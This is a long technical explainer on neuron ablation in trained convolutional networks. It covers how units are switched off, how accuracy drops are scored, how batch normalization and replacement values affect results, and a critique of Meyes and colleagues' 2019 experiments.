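# Neuron ablation in convolutional networks: measuring which units matter, and how the results vary across seeds and layers

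## What it means to ablate a unit, and how the damage is measured

Neuron ablation is a way of studying a trained neural network by switching off one small part, leaving the rest alone, and measuring how much worse the network performs. Experimenters use the drop in performance as a measure of the part's importance. Researchers have used the method mostly on convolutional neural networks, the dominant kind of image-recognition network in the 2010s, and most of the founding experiments date from 2016 to 2020. Morcos and Barrett (2018) explain in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* that deleting an important neuron should hurt performance badly, while deleting an unimportant one should have little effect. The measured importance also depends on what the experimenter chooses to delete and how they score the damage.

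### Convolutional networks in brief

An image classifier takes an image as a grid of pixel values and outputs a score for each class it can recognize, such as "bedroom" or "waterfall". The class with the highest score is its answer. The classifier computes these scores through a series of layers, and most of the computation happens in the convolutional ones. A convolutional layer has a set of filters, each a small block of learned weights. The network slides each filter across the image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath, sums the products and adds a learned number called the bias. The results form a grid called the filter's feature map, which has high values where the image resembles the pattern in the weights. The next layer's filters do the same with all of these feature maps together.

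The first layer of AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet recognition contest in 2012, has 96 filters, according to the Stanford course notes CS231n, *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*. Each filter covers 11 by 11 pixels in three colors, so it has 363 weights plus a bias, and it produces a map of 55 by 55 outputs. In total, the layer uses 34,944 weights and biases to produce 290,400 outputs. These outputs then go through an activation function, usually the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Pooling layers shrink the maps. The network ends with fully connected layers, in which every neuron takes all the outputs of the previous layer as input, and the last of these layers produces the class scores. Early layers tend to detect simple features such as edges, and later layers more complex ones, such as the car headlights mentioned in *CNN Explainer* (2020).

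Training sets the filters. It starts from random weights, runs labeled images through the network, computes a loss (a number that grows with the errors), and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A random seed determines the starting weights and the order of the images. Training with another seed produces a different network, which may have nearly the same accuracy, but its filter 12 has no particular relation to filter 12 in the first network.

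### What counts as a unit

Ablation researchers mostly treat each feature map as one unit instead of calling each of those 290,400 outputs a neuron, because the 3,025 outputs in a map all come from the same weights and compute the same thing at different places. *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) uses "unit" for a single neuron in a fully connected network and for an entire feature map in a convolutional one. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) names the learned filter as the basic unit, which gives the same count because each filter makes one map. By this count, AlexNet's first layer has 96 units.

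In *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) zero individual weights rather than whole units. They call these weights "weight-level neurons" and warn that zeroing them is different from deactivating a unit. Zeroing one of a filter's 363 weights slightly alters its feature map at many positions, while zeroing the unit removes the whole map from the next layer's input.

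Removing a whole neuron can do less damage than removing just one of its connections. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, evolved a small network to play the arcade game Space Invaders, then cut every neuron and every connection, one at a time. The most damaging single cut was to a connection from one neuron back to itself. Silencing that neuron, which removed all eleven of its connections including the loop, barely changed the score. The loop probably limited the neuron's activity, so cutting only the loop left the neuron free to disrupt the rest of the network.

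Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, removed groups of filters with similar weights from VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier, taking between 1% and 25% of the filters in a convolutional layer. Removing a group of similar filters tests whether the network can do without a whole kind of feature, whereas removing a single filter may leave other copies of that feature in place. The same percentage removes more filters from a wider layer, since a quarter is 16 filters in a 64-filter layer and 128 in a 512-filter layer.

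In a network like VGG-19, where each layer feeds only the next, setting every output of one layer to zero stops all information about the image from reaching later layers. Every image then gets the same scores, and accuracy falls to chance regardless of what the layer did. Removing a whole layer is therefore informative only in networks where the signal can bypass it, such as residual networks (ResNets), whose shortcut connections skip over layers.

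### The procedure

For single units the experiment runs as follows.

1. Train the network, then freeze its weights.
2. Run it on held-out images, which played no part in training, and record the baseline accuracy overall and for each class.
3. Switch off one unit and leave everything else intact.
4. Run the same images again and record the new accuracies.
5. Restore the unit and go on to the next.

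Experimenters do not retrain the network between steps 3 and 4, so the remaining weights cannot adapt. Restoring each unit keeps its damage from affecting the next unit's measurement. Experimenters skip this step when they want the damage to accumulate. Morcos and colleagues, for example, ablated increasing numbers of units in random order, producing a curve that starts at the intact network's accuracy and ends at chance.

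Ablating a unit usually means making it output zero for every image. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) does this by setting the unit's weights and bias to zero, while Bau and colleagues set the output itself to zero. The output can also be replaced with other values, which can change the result.

The measured damage also depends on the choice of images. Morcos and colleagues scored some of their networks on training images because they had trained those networks on shuffled labels, which leave nothing to generalize. This measures what a network needs to reproduce its training set, which may differ from what it needs to classify new images. Bau and colleagues rank units by importance on training images, then measure the effect of removing the most important ones on held-out images. A unit that ranks first out of several hundred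 does so partly by luck, and measuring its removal on the same images would count that luck again.

### Scoring the damage

Zhou and colleagues distinguish three scores. Suppose the test set has $K$ classes and $n_k$ images of class $k$. The intact network classifies $c_k$ of these correctly, and the network without unit $u$ classifies $c_k^{(u)}$ correctly. In percentage points, the class accuracy drop is

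$$d_k(u) = 100 \cdot \frac{c_k - c_k^{(u)}}{n_k},$$

the overall accuracy drop is

$$D(u) = 100 \cdot \frac{\sum_k \left(c_k - c_k^{(u)}\right)}{\sum_k n_k},$$

and the maximum class accuracy drop is $M(u) = \max_k d_k(u)$. When all classes have the same number of images, $D(u)$ is the plain average of the $K$ class drops. A negative $d_k$ means that the network got better at class $k$ without the unit, which does happen; Meyes and colleagues saw it regularly.

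For example, suppose a network correctly classifies 800 of 1,000 images, with 100 images in each of ten classes. Switching off one unit lowers the number of correct answers from 90 to 60 in one class, raises it from 70 to 80 in another, and leaves the other eight classes unchanged. The total falls from 800 to 780, so overall accuracy drops by 2 percentage points. The class drops are 30, −10 and eight zeros, which average 2, and the maximum class drop is 30.

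The two scores can differ much more when there are more classes. If an ablation reduces accuracy on one class to zero and leaves the others unchanged, overall accuracy falls by at most $100/K$ points, which is 0.27 points for 365 classes. Zhou and colleagues found a similar case in AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Removing a unit in the fifth convolutional layer that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, so the unit would seem unimportant judging by $D$ alone. But accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

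$M$ has its own weakness because it is based on few images. The Places test had 200 images per class, so 23 points for the youth hostel class corresponds to 46 images. The ImageNet test set that Zhou and colleagues also used had 50 images per class, so a single image changes a class's accuracy by 2 points.

Papers also differ in what they count as a correct answer, which makes the drops in accuracy they report hard to compare. Bau and colleagues score each class as a two-way choice between that class and all the rest, balanced so that guessing gives 50%. On this scale their scene classifier, a VGG-16, reached 81.4% for ski resorts, although its accuracy over all 365 classes was 53.3%. For ImageNet, Morcos and colleagues use top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the five highest scores. An ablation that moves the true class from first place to third therefore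 doesn't lower top-5 accuracy. The change in loss is a more sensitive measure because the loss can change before any answer does.

### Lesions in brains

Ablation comes from physiology. Around 1800 the anatomist Franz Gall proposed that different regions of the cerebrum house different faculties, and the French physician Pierre Flourens tested the idea by cutting parts out of animals' brains. According to *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?*, animals without a cerebellum lost coordination and balance, but small cuts in the cerebrum produced no specific deficits, so Flourens concluded that mental functions are spread across all of it. His instruments were too crude for precise lesions, which weakens the conclusion. According to *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum*, Gall objected that the damage might extend beyond the removed part, and that the loss of a function does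 not prove that the removed part alone was responsible for it.

Evidence for localization came in the 1860s from Paul Broca's patient "Tan", who had lost his speech and had a lesion in the left frontal lobe. But *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience* records later complaints that Tan's damage was extensive and poorly examined. In the twentieth century, the psychologist Karl Lashley took a view closer to Flourens's. W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* describes his view that intact regions could take over the memory functions of destroyed ones, and that performance declined with the amount of tissue lost.

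Silencing one chosen neuron in a living brain is technically hard. In an artificial network, as Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) point out in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, an experimenter can delete exactly the intended neuron and observe the response of every other one. This removes the practical difficulty Gall raised about the edge of the lesion, but his other objection applies to networks as much as to brains.

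### Two other things that go by similar names

Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, borrowed the word "ablation" from biology in 1975 to describe removing a system's components one by one to see what each contributes, according to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). In most machine-learning papers, researchers now use an "ablation study" to justify the design of a new method. They leave out or alter a component, usually train the altered version from the start, and report the difference. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025) separates such studies from what it calls neuroscientifically inspired ablations, which disable weights in a network that has finished training.

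Removing part of a trained network can have a very different effect from training the network without that part. The original DETR paper reports that a version of DETR, a network that finds objects in images, lost only 3.9 points of average precision when built without any encoder blocks (the layers that first process the image features). Hütten and colleagues instead zeroed half of the attention weights in the trained DETR's encoder at random, and it lost 39 points on a measure of how well it places its boxes. The two figures aren't directly comparable because they use different measures. But a network built without a component can learn to compensate for its absence during training, while a network trained with the component can't do so without retraining.

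Pruning also removes weights or filters, but its purpose is to make a network smaller and faster. Engineers look for the parts that matter least, so that removing them barely changes performance, and they usually retrain the network afterwards to recover the lost accuracy. Pruning researchers sometimes remove each filter in turn and rank the filters by the change in loss. This is called an oracle ranking, and it uses the same procedure as the ablation described above. For this reason, Barrett and colleagues use pruning results as evidence about which units matter. Hütten and colleagues argue that the aims differ too much for any meaningful comparison with ablation studies, which seems too strict given the shared procedure. The relevant pruning figures are those measured before retraining.

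### What a drop in accuracy can establish

A clear drop in accuracy supports the fairly narrow claim that this trained network relies on this unit to classify these images, given the rest of its units as they are. A correlation between the unit's activity and a class can't establish this, because a unit may respond strongly to beds while the later layers make no use of it. Ablation can distinguish such a unit from one the network relies on to recognize bedrooms.

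The damage from ablating a unit does not show what the unit computes. Jonas and Kording (2017) demonstrated this problem in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by disabling transistors one at a time in a simulated 1970s processor that ran three video games. Of these, 1,565 had no effect when disabled, 1,560 prevented every game from starting, and some of the others stopped only one game. The transistors implement simple operations such as addition, and one game happened to need a particular operation that the others did not, so it would be wrong to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". The same doubt applies to a unit labeled a "bedroom unit" because ablating it lowers accuracy on that class. Ablation also shows a component's causal importance but not the causal relations between components, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability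 methods.

A drop near zero is harder to interpret than a large one. The unit may be idle, another unit may carry the same information, or the test set may lack the images for which the unit matters. A large drop is also ambiguous, because the next layer still receives a value of zero from the ablated unit. If that layer rarely received zero from the unit during training, some of the damage comes from the unusual input rather than from the loss of the unit's information.

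## Ways of switching a unit off, and why the choice changes the result

An experimenter can switch a unit off by setting its incoming weights and bias to zero, setting its output to zero, or fixing its output at its average over a set of images. Each method normally makes the unit's output constant, so it carries no information about the image. But the constant can differ between methods, and a badly chosen one harms the network's performance beyond the effect of losing that information.

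### Zeroing the weights or zeroing the output

Without batch normalization, a convolutional unit computes $z = w * x + b$, where $x$ is the layer's input, $w$ the filter, $b$ the bias and $*$ convolution. If $w$ and $b$ are zero, $z$ is zero everywhere, and so is the output of the ReLU that follows. Zeroing the weights and bias therefore has the same effect as zeroing the output. Zhou and colleagues zeroed weights rather than outputs in AlexNet, but this made no difference because AlexNet predates batch normalization.

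Zeroing a unit's incoming weights differs from zeroing its output when a step after the weighted sum turns zero into another number. The sigmoid function turns zero into 0.5, so a sigmoid unit without weights or a bias outputs 0.5 for every image. A ReLU unit that loses its weights but keeps a positive bias outputs that bias. The digit classifier that Meyes and colleagues ablated had no biases, so they only needed to zero a neuron's incoming weights to silence it. Silencing a unit is harder in their image classifier, VGG-19, because it used batch normalization.

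### The constant that batch normalization leaves behind

Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalization in *Batch Normalization* (2015), and many later convolutional networks apply it between the weighted sum and the activation function. In a trained network it computes, for each feature map,

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}} + \beta.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the filter's weighted sums, as estimated during training, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned scale and shift, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Zeroing the filter's weights and bias makes $z$ zero, but the normalization still runs and returns

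$$y_0 = \beta - \frac{\gamma\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}.$$

If we ignore $\varepsilon$ and set $\gamma = 1$, $\beta = 0.2$, $\mu = -0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$, then $y_0 = 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7$, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The ablated unit therefore outputs 0.7 at every position of its map, for every image. If $\mu$ were $+0.5$, $y_0$ would be $-0.3$ and the ReLU would turn it into zero. The same operation can thus silence one unit in a layer and leave another with a constant positive output.

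This constant is more unusual the further $\mu$ is from zero. The weighted sum averages $\mu$ over the training images, so a sum of zero lies $|\mu|/\sigma$ standard deviations from the average. With $\mu = -3$ and the other values as before, the unit outputs 3.2 everywhere, which is three standard deviations above its pre-ReLU average. The next layer then receives the input it would get if the filter's pattern were strongly present across the whole image.

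The table gives the output of the example unit under several operations. The last row assumes that the normalized values follow a bell curve.

| Operation on the example unit | Output after the ReLU |
|---|---|
| Zero the filter's weights and bias only | 0.7 |
| Set $\gamma$ to zero | 0.2 |
| Set both $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to zero | 0 |
| Set the output itself to zero | 0 |
| Fix the output at its mean | about 0.51 |

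Pruning researchers have repeatedly found that a zeroed filter can still produce a constant after batch normalization, so it can't simply be deleted. *Domino Saliency Metrics* (2022) notes that a zero input to batch normalization does not always give a zero output, and assumes that pruning a channel also zeroes its normalization parameters. *ResRep* (2020) discards those parameters along with the filter. *CR-SFP* (2023) instead computes the constant in advance and merges it into the next layer, which preserves its effect. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) places a multiplicative gate on each feature map immediately after the normalization, so setting the gate to zero removes the entire output, including the constant.

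Another solution is to fold the normalization into the preceding convolution, which *Holistic Filter Pruning for Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes as a way to speed up a trained network. The folded filter has weights $\gamma w/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}$ and bias $\beta + \gamma(b-\mu)/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}$, and it gives the same output as the original filter followed by normalization. The leftover constant is now part of the bias, so zeroing the folded weights and bias makes the unit's output zero.

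Meyes and colleagues describe setting the weights and biases of the chosen filters in VGG-19 to zero, "effectively eliminating any activation". This does eliminate all activation if they also zeroed the normalization parameters or had folded them into the filters. If they left the normalization alone, some of the ablated filters still passed a positive constant to the next layer, and the accuracy drops include the effect of those constants. The measured drops could then be too large or too small, since a constant near a unit's usual output may do less damage than zero would. *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning* (2019), which temporarily zeroes filters during training, specifies which parameters it zeroes. One experiment zeroes only the filter weights, and a variant also zeroes the normalization's scale and shift.

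Morcos and colleagues avoided the problem by ablating in "activation space, rather than weight space", meaning they fixed the unit's output directly. This works for any architecture, as long as the experimenter fixes the output after the unit's last step. Setting the value to zero before the normalization would bring the constant back.

### Zero or the mean

Once the experimenter controls the output directly, they still have to choose its value. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, proves a simple equivalence that shows what is at stake. Suppose the next layer computes $Wa + b$ from the outputs $a$ of the current one. Fixing the output of unit $j$ at a constant $c$ has exactly the same effect as deleting the unit and changing the next layer's bias to

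$$b' = b + c\,W_j,$$

where $W_j$ holds the unit's outgoing weights. Zero ablation deletes the unit and leaves the bias alone. Mean ablation deletes it and adds its average contribution to the bias. In a convolutional layer the equivalence fails slightly at the edges of the image. *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers* (2018) points out that networks often pad their feature maps with a border of extra values, usually zeros, so a filter at the edge covers a mixture of the constant and the padding.

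The best argument for mean ablation comes from units whose output hardly varies. Suppose a unit outputs 5 for every image, and a neuron in the next layer gives it a weight of 2. The unit always adds 10 to that neuron's sum and carries no information about the image. Zero ablation removes the 10, which may push the sum below zero and switch off the second neuron too. The experimenter would then record a large drop in accuracy and call the first unit important. Mean ablation would replace 5 with 5 and change nothing. Evci (2018), in *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks*, used this reasoning to find useless units in small networks, including convolutional ones. He defined a unit as dead if replacing its output with the mean barely raises the loss, and removed such units by folding their mean output into the next layer's biases. *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing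 Trained Networks* (2025) removes low-variance neurons in the same way from MLP blocks, which are stacks of fully connected layers.

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, also chose the mean. When they removed a filter from Inception-v3 or SqueezeNet, they fixed its output at its mean over a set of validation images. They did this because it stops information from flowing through the filter but preserves the average signal leaving the layer, which zeros would change. They call this "zeroing out" a filter, so an operation's name isn't a reliable guide to the value used.

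Morcos and colleagues found the opposite in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. They ablated increasing numbers of feature maps, replacing the outputs with either zero or the mean over the training set. Ablating to zero did significantly less damage, so they used zero in all their other experiments. They computed the means separately for each position in the feature map, so an ablated unit produced a fixed average map rather than a single repeated number.

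Their result is less strange than it looks, because many ReLU units output zero most of the time. Suppose a unit outputs 10 for the 5% of images that contain a bed and 0 for the rest. Its mean is 0.5, a value it never takes. Zero ablation gives the correct output for 95% of the images, while mean ablation gives a slightly wrong output for all of them. In general, replacing a unit's output $a$ by a constant $c$ causes an average squared error of

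$$\mathrm{Var}(a) + (\bar a - c)^2,$$

where $\bar a$ is the mean. The mean always minimizes this error, but for the bed unit it only reduces it from 5 to 4.75. For the unit that always outputs 5, it reduces the error from 25 to zero. So the mean has a large advantage for steady units and almost none for units that are rarely active, and for those the constant small signal may cost more than the reduced error gains. Morcos and colleagues give a similar warning: fixing a unit at a value that it rarely takes is likely to hurt performance drastically. But their experiment doesn't establish that this is why the mean did worse, and it compares the two values only for cumulative ablation, where hundreds of small disturbances can add up. The order might be different for single units.

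### How a constant misleads later layers

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the information that the unit carried about the image. Spoofing is the damage caused by false information that the replacement value inserts. This value may make the network treat the image like a different one. It may also be inconsistent with the other units' activations, so that later layers receive a combination that never occurred in training.

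Setting a unit to zero or to its mean can give the next layer of a convolutional network an input that it has rarely or never received. For the bed unit, zero means "no bed", and if the units for pillows and headboards are active in the same image, the combination may be rare. For a unit that is always on, zero is outside the normal range. The mean is inside the range, but the unit may never take that value, and a flat or blurred map at the mean lacks the peaks of a real feature map.

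Li and Janson argue that importance should measure only the effect of deleting a unit's information. They therefore compare methods that replace the unit's output with something independent of the image, since these all delete the same information. If one constant lowers performance less than another, the difference must come from spoofing. By this argument, the less damaging value is better. That would favor zero in the CIFAR-10 networks of Morcos and colleagues, but another value may do less damage in other networks.

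### Newer replacement values

Later researchers have looked for replacement values that add as little damage as possible, mostly in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama proposed peak ablation, which replaces a neuron's output with roughly its most common value. They find this value by sorting the neuron's outputs into narrow bins and taking the middle of the fullest bin. They tested the method on three language models and one vision transformer, ablating randomly chosen neurons in the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the input.

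With half of these attention neurons ablated, the language model Mistral 7B's accuracy at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) fell from 60.1% to 51.3% under peak ablation, 49.7% under mean ablation and 48.0% under zero ablation. In the vision transformer, the three methods did not differ significantly. They lowered accuracy from 80.3% to between 47.7% and 48.7%, and the random choice of neurons affected the result more than the choice of method. Replacing the neurons' outputs with those from an input of random pixels lowered accuracy further, to 39.3%. Pochinkov and colleagues found that most attention neurons have outputs centered on zero, which explains why peak, mean and zero ablation gave similar results.

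The peak ablation experiments did not include a convolutional network. In such networks, a ReLU unit's most common output is often exactly zero, and peak ablation would then match zero ablation to within the width of a bin. That would fit the CIFAR-10 result.

Li and Janson's own proposal, optimal ablation, searches for the best constant directly:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_a(X),\, M(X)\big).$$

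$M(X)$ is the intact network's output for input $X$, $M_a(X)$ is its output when the ablated part has the value $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss that measures how far apart the two are. Gradient descent adjusts $a$ to reduce the average loss, starting from the mean, while the network's weights stay fixed. No replacement that is independent of the input can do better on average than the best constant, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, and its average loss can't be lower than that of the best constant in the mixture.

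They compared the methods in GPT-2-small, a language model from 2019, on sentences where the model has to work out which of two people received something. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. If their argument is right, most of the damage they measured with zero ablation in that model came from the choice of zero as the replacement value.

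The ranking of components changed too. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with a reference ranking, which they obtained by replacing a component's output with its output for the same sentence with different names. This replacement removes the relevant information and disturbs little else. The rank correlation with the reference was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. These components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, which are much larger than a single feature map, so the figures don't carry over to convolutional units. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find the relevant parts of language models, also uses optimal ablation. It fits the constants on training examples and uses separate validation examples to decide when to stop.

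Optimal ablation loosens the rule against retraining. Fixing a unit at a constant amounts to shifting the next layer's bias, so searching for the best constant trains that bias a little, in the one direction the unit's outgoing weights allow. The method therefore measures the damage that remains after this small adjustment.

Asiaee gives an approximate formula for the best constant, which also shows when it equals the mean. For each image $s$, let $a_s$ be the unit's output, $g_s$ the slope of the loss with respect to that output, and $h_s$ its curvature. Approximating the change in loss by $g_s(c-a_s) + \tfrac{1}{2}h_s(c-a_s)^2$ and minimizing the total over all images gives

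$$c^* = \frac{\sum_s h_s a_s - \sum_s g_s}{\sum_s h_s},$$

provided the total curvature is positive. The formula is an average that gives more weight to images where the loss is sensitive to the unit, plus a correction in the direction that lowers the loss. If the slopes are zero and the curvature is the same for every image, $c^*$ is the plain mean.

Replacing each unit's output with the constant that works best for that unit alone can work poorly when many units are replaced together. Asiaee removed between a quarter and three quarters of the units in one layer of DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer which scored 84.6% with all its units. Before retraining, the version with individually fitted constants scored between 71.6% and 76.1%, while two versions based on means stayed above 83%. The versions removed different units, so the constants may not explain the whole gap. But in a small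 convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, Asiaee traced a similar failure to interactions between units, and fitting the constants jointly reduced it.

To measure how much accuracy drops on each class, the experimenter also has to decide which images to average over. The bed unit's average output is 0.5 over all classes but might be 9 over bedrooms alone. Fixing the output at 9 would barely affect accuracy on bedrooms, because a value that high still indicates a bed. The unit would then seem unimportant for a class that depends on it. A constant optimized on bedroom images alone would have the same flaw. The experimenter should therefore compute one replacement value over images of all classes and use it for every class.

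## The 2019 experiments of Meyes and colleagues

Richard Meyes studied the visual cortex at a German research center from 2013 to 2015, then moved to machine learning. In 2019 he and his colleagues applied the lesion method to two image classifiers, a very small network that recognizes handwritten digits and the much larger VGG-19. Morcos and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues had both published single-unit ablations in 2018, so Meyes overstates his priority when he says, in an interview with his employer, the Institute for Technologies and Management of Digital Transformation in Wuppertal, that his dissertation was the first work to apply neuroscience-inspired ablation to individual artificial neurons. But his group also removed units in pairs, examined whether the weights could explain a unit's importance, and retrained the damaged networks. In *Research Studies*, a chapter of the dissertation,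 Meyes (2022) describes the goal as applying the neuroscientific approach to artificial networks.

### Single units in a digit classifier

The digit classifier was fully connected, so its units were single neurons rather than feature maps. Its input was the 784 pixels of an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two hidden layers, of 20 and 10 units, led to ten outputs, one for each digit. Without biases, that makes 15,980 weights, of which 15,680 lead into the first hidden layer. The intact network classified 94.6% of the images correctly.

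Meyes and colleagues removed single units from the first hidden layer and found very unequal damage. Four of the 20 units show the range.

| Unit removed | Overall accuracy drop (points) | Remaining accuracy | Fewest digits that could account for the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 | 50.1% | 5 |
| 3 | 25.4 | 69.2% | 3 |
| 19 | 11.6 | 83.0% | 2 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 93.2% | 1 |

Each digit makes up about 10% of the images, so errors on any one digit can add at most about 10 points to the drop in the last column. Removing unit 12 must therefore have lowered accuracy on at least half of the digits. Removing unit 6 caused only a small overall drop, but accuracy on a single digit may have fallen much more.

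In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) summarize the results as showing that removing units that encode general features badly hurts overall accuracy, while removing units that encode features of particular classes has a smaller but noticeable effect. Removing a class-specific unit sometimes improved accuracy on an unrelated digit.

Such a gain doesn't necessarily mean that the damaged network recognizes the digit better. If the removed unit used to lower the score for 8, the network will now classify more images as 8, including more real eights but also more threes and fives. In the extreme case, a network that classifies every image as 8 has perfect accuracy on eights but can't tell digits apart. The false eights reduce accuracy only on the other digits. To distinguish a real improvement from a general shift toward 8, an experimenter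 would also need to know what share of the images classified as 8 are actually eights.

The drop of 44.5 points from removing a single unit occurred in a very narrow network. One unit is 5% of a 20-unit layer, and all information about the image has to pass through those 20 units. Larger networks are usually much less fragile.

### Removing two units at once

Meyes and colleagues also removed units in pairs. If two units contribute separately to the network's accuracy, removing both should cost roughly the sum of the single drops. The difference between the actual and the expected damage is

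$$I(u,v) = D(u,v) - D(u) - D(v),$$

where $D(u,v)$ is the overall accuracy drop with both units gone. This difference was often positive, meaning that the pair did more damage than the two single removals added together. Amjad and colleagues read this as a sign of redundancy. If two units both detect the loop at the top of a 9, the network can lose either one and still see the loop, but it can't lose both.

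Redundancy in this sense isn't the only thing that makes $I$ positive. Suppose the correct digit leads its closest rival by 5, and two units that detect different features, say a loop and a vertical stroke, each contribute 3 to that lead. Removing either unit leaves a lead of 2 and a correct answer. Removing both puts the correct digit 1 behind, and the network gets the image wrong. Accuracy depends only on whether the correct digit comes first, so the first removal shrinks the lead without changing the score. A positive $I$ shows that one unit can compensate for the loss of another, but not that the two carry the same information.

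Removing unit 6 by itself lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, but removing it might do far more damage in a network that has already lost another unit. An experimenter can test all 190 pairs in a layer of 20 units, but a layer of 512 filters has 130,816 pairs.

Amjad and colleagues found the same pattern in wider networks. They trained fully connected classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 units on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, and classifiers with four hidden layers on CIFAR-10. They averaged results over 50 networks per setting on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and over 35 on CIFAR-10. Removing a single unit often had almost no effect, while removing many together often did more damage than the sum of the single removals, so they based their analysis on cumulative ablation.

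### Units whose weights changed most

To explain why units 12 and 6 differ in importance, Meyes and colleagues proposed that the important units are those whose incoming weights changed most during training. They used the Mann–Whitney test to compare the distributions of each unit's incoming weights before and after training, and took the p-value as a measure of change, with a lower p-value indicating a bigger change. Removing units with low p-values tended to hurt accuracy most.

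They then trained 20 new networks and repeated the analysis on all 400 first-layer units. The relation appeared again, although the effects on individual digits differed between networks. This repetition is the strongest evidence, because a correlation over 20 units from one network could easily be a peculiarity of that network. However, the 400 units are not independent, since units in the same network are trained together and each do part of the same task. The experiment is therefore better counted as 20 repetitions than as 400.

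A relation of this kind is plausible, given how training works. Training changes the weight from input $i$ to unit $j$ in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}} = \delta_j\, x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the input and $\delta_j$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the unit's weighted sum. If the later layers barely use unit $j$, then $\delta_j$ is small, and the unit's weights hardly move. If the loss depends heavily on the unit, its weights get larger updates. A large total change is thus a rough record of how much the loss depended on the unit over the course of training.

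The extreme case is a ReLU unit that outputs zero for every training image. Its $\delta_j$ is always zero, so it keeps its random starting weights (unless training uses weight decay), and removing it does not reduce accuracy. A few such dead units in each network would be enough to produce a correlation between weight change and importance, even if the two were only weakly related among the working units. An analysis restricted to active units would show how much of the correlation the dead units explain.

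Meyes and colleagues describe the method as determining importance "solely based on the weight structure of single units". Once training is over, it needs no test images or ablations, but it does need a copy of the starting weights, so it can't be used on most networks that people download ready-trained.

### What the p-value does and doesn't measure

The Mann–Whitney test works by comparing pairs of values. Take one weight from before training and one from after, and note which is larger. Do this for every possible pair. If training left the distribution as it was, the later weight should be larger in about half of the pairs. Let $\hat P$ be the actual share. With $n$ weights in each group, the test asks how far $\hat P$ lies from one half in units of its expected random variation:

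$$z = \frac{\hat P - \tfrac12}{\sqrt{(2n+1)/(12n^2)}}.$$

The p-value is the probability of a $z$ at least this far from zero if both groups came from the same distribution.

The test therefore responds to a shift, where the weights move up or down as a group, but responds poorly to a widening of their distribution. Training often widens the distribution, because a unit that learns to detect a stroke needs strongly positive weights for some pixels and strongly negative ones for others. If the weights spread out symmetrically around zero, a later weight is still larger than an earlier one in half of the pairs, so $\hat P$ stays near 0.5 however far the weights spread, and the unit appears barely changed.

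Simulations by Fagerland (2012), in *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies*, show how much the test's response to a difference in spread depends on the shape of the distribution. He drew two groups of 1,000 values from distributions with equal means and medians but different spreads, and counted how often the test gave a p-value below 0.05. With mildly skewed distributions, this happened in 8.6% of runs when the spreads differed by 10%, compared with the 5% expected by chance, and in 61.7% when they differed by 50%. With strongly skewed distributions, it happened in every run even when the spreads differed by only 5%. In the mildly skewed case, a 50% difference in spread moved the underlying probability only from 0.50 to 0.53, the same change as shifting one of two equally wide bell curves by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The measure can therefore give the same score to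 a unit whose weights moved slightly in one direction and to one whose weights spread out by half.

The test can also miss change altogether. Suppose half of a unit's weights go from −0.05 to 0.05 during training, and the other half go from 0.05 to −0.05. Every weight has changed sign and the unit now detects the opposite pattern, but the weight distributions before and after training are identical. The test misses the change because it does not pair each weight's earlier value with its later one. The average absolute change per weight would reveal both this case and the symmetric widening.

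Another problem is that a p-value depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the difference, so it isn't an effect size. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* (Motulsky, 2014) gives the example of two groups with means of 10 and 12 and standard deviations of 5. With 3 values in each group, a t-test gives a p-value of 0.65. With 300 values in each, the same difference gives 0.000001.

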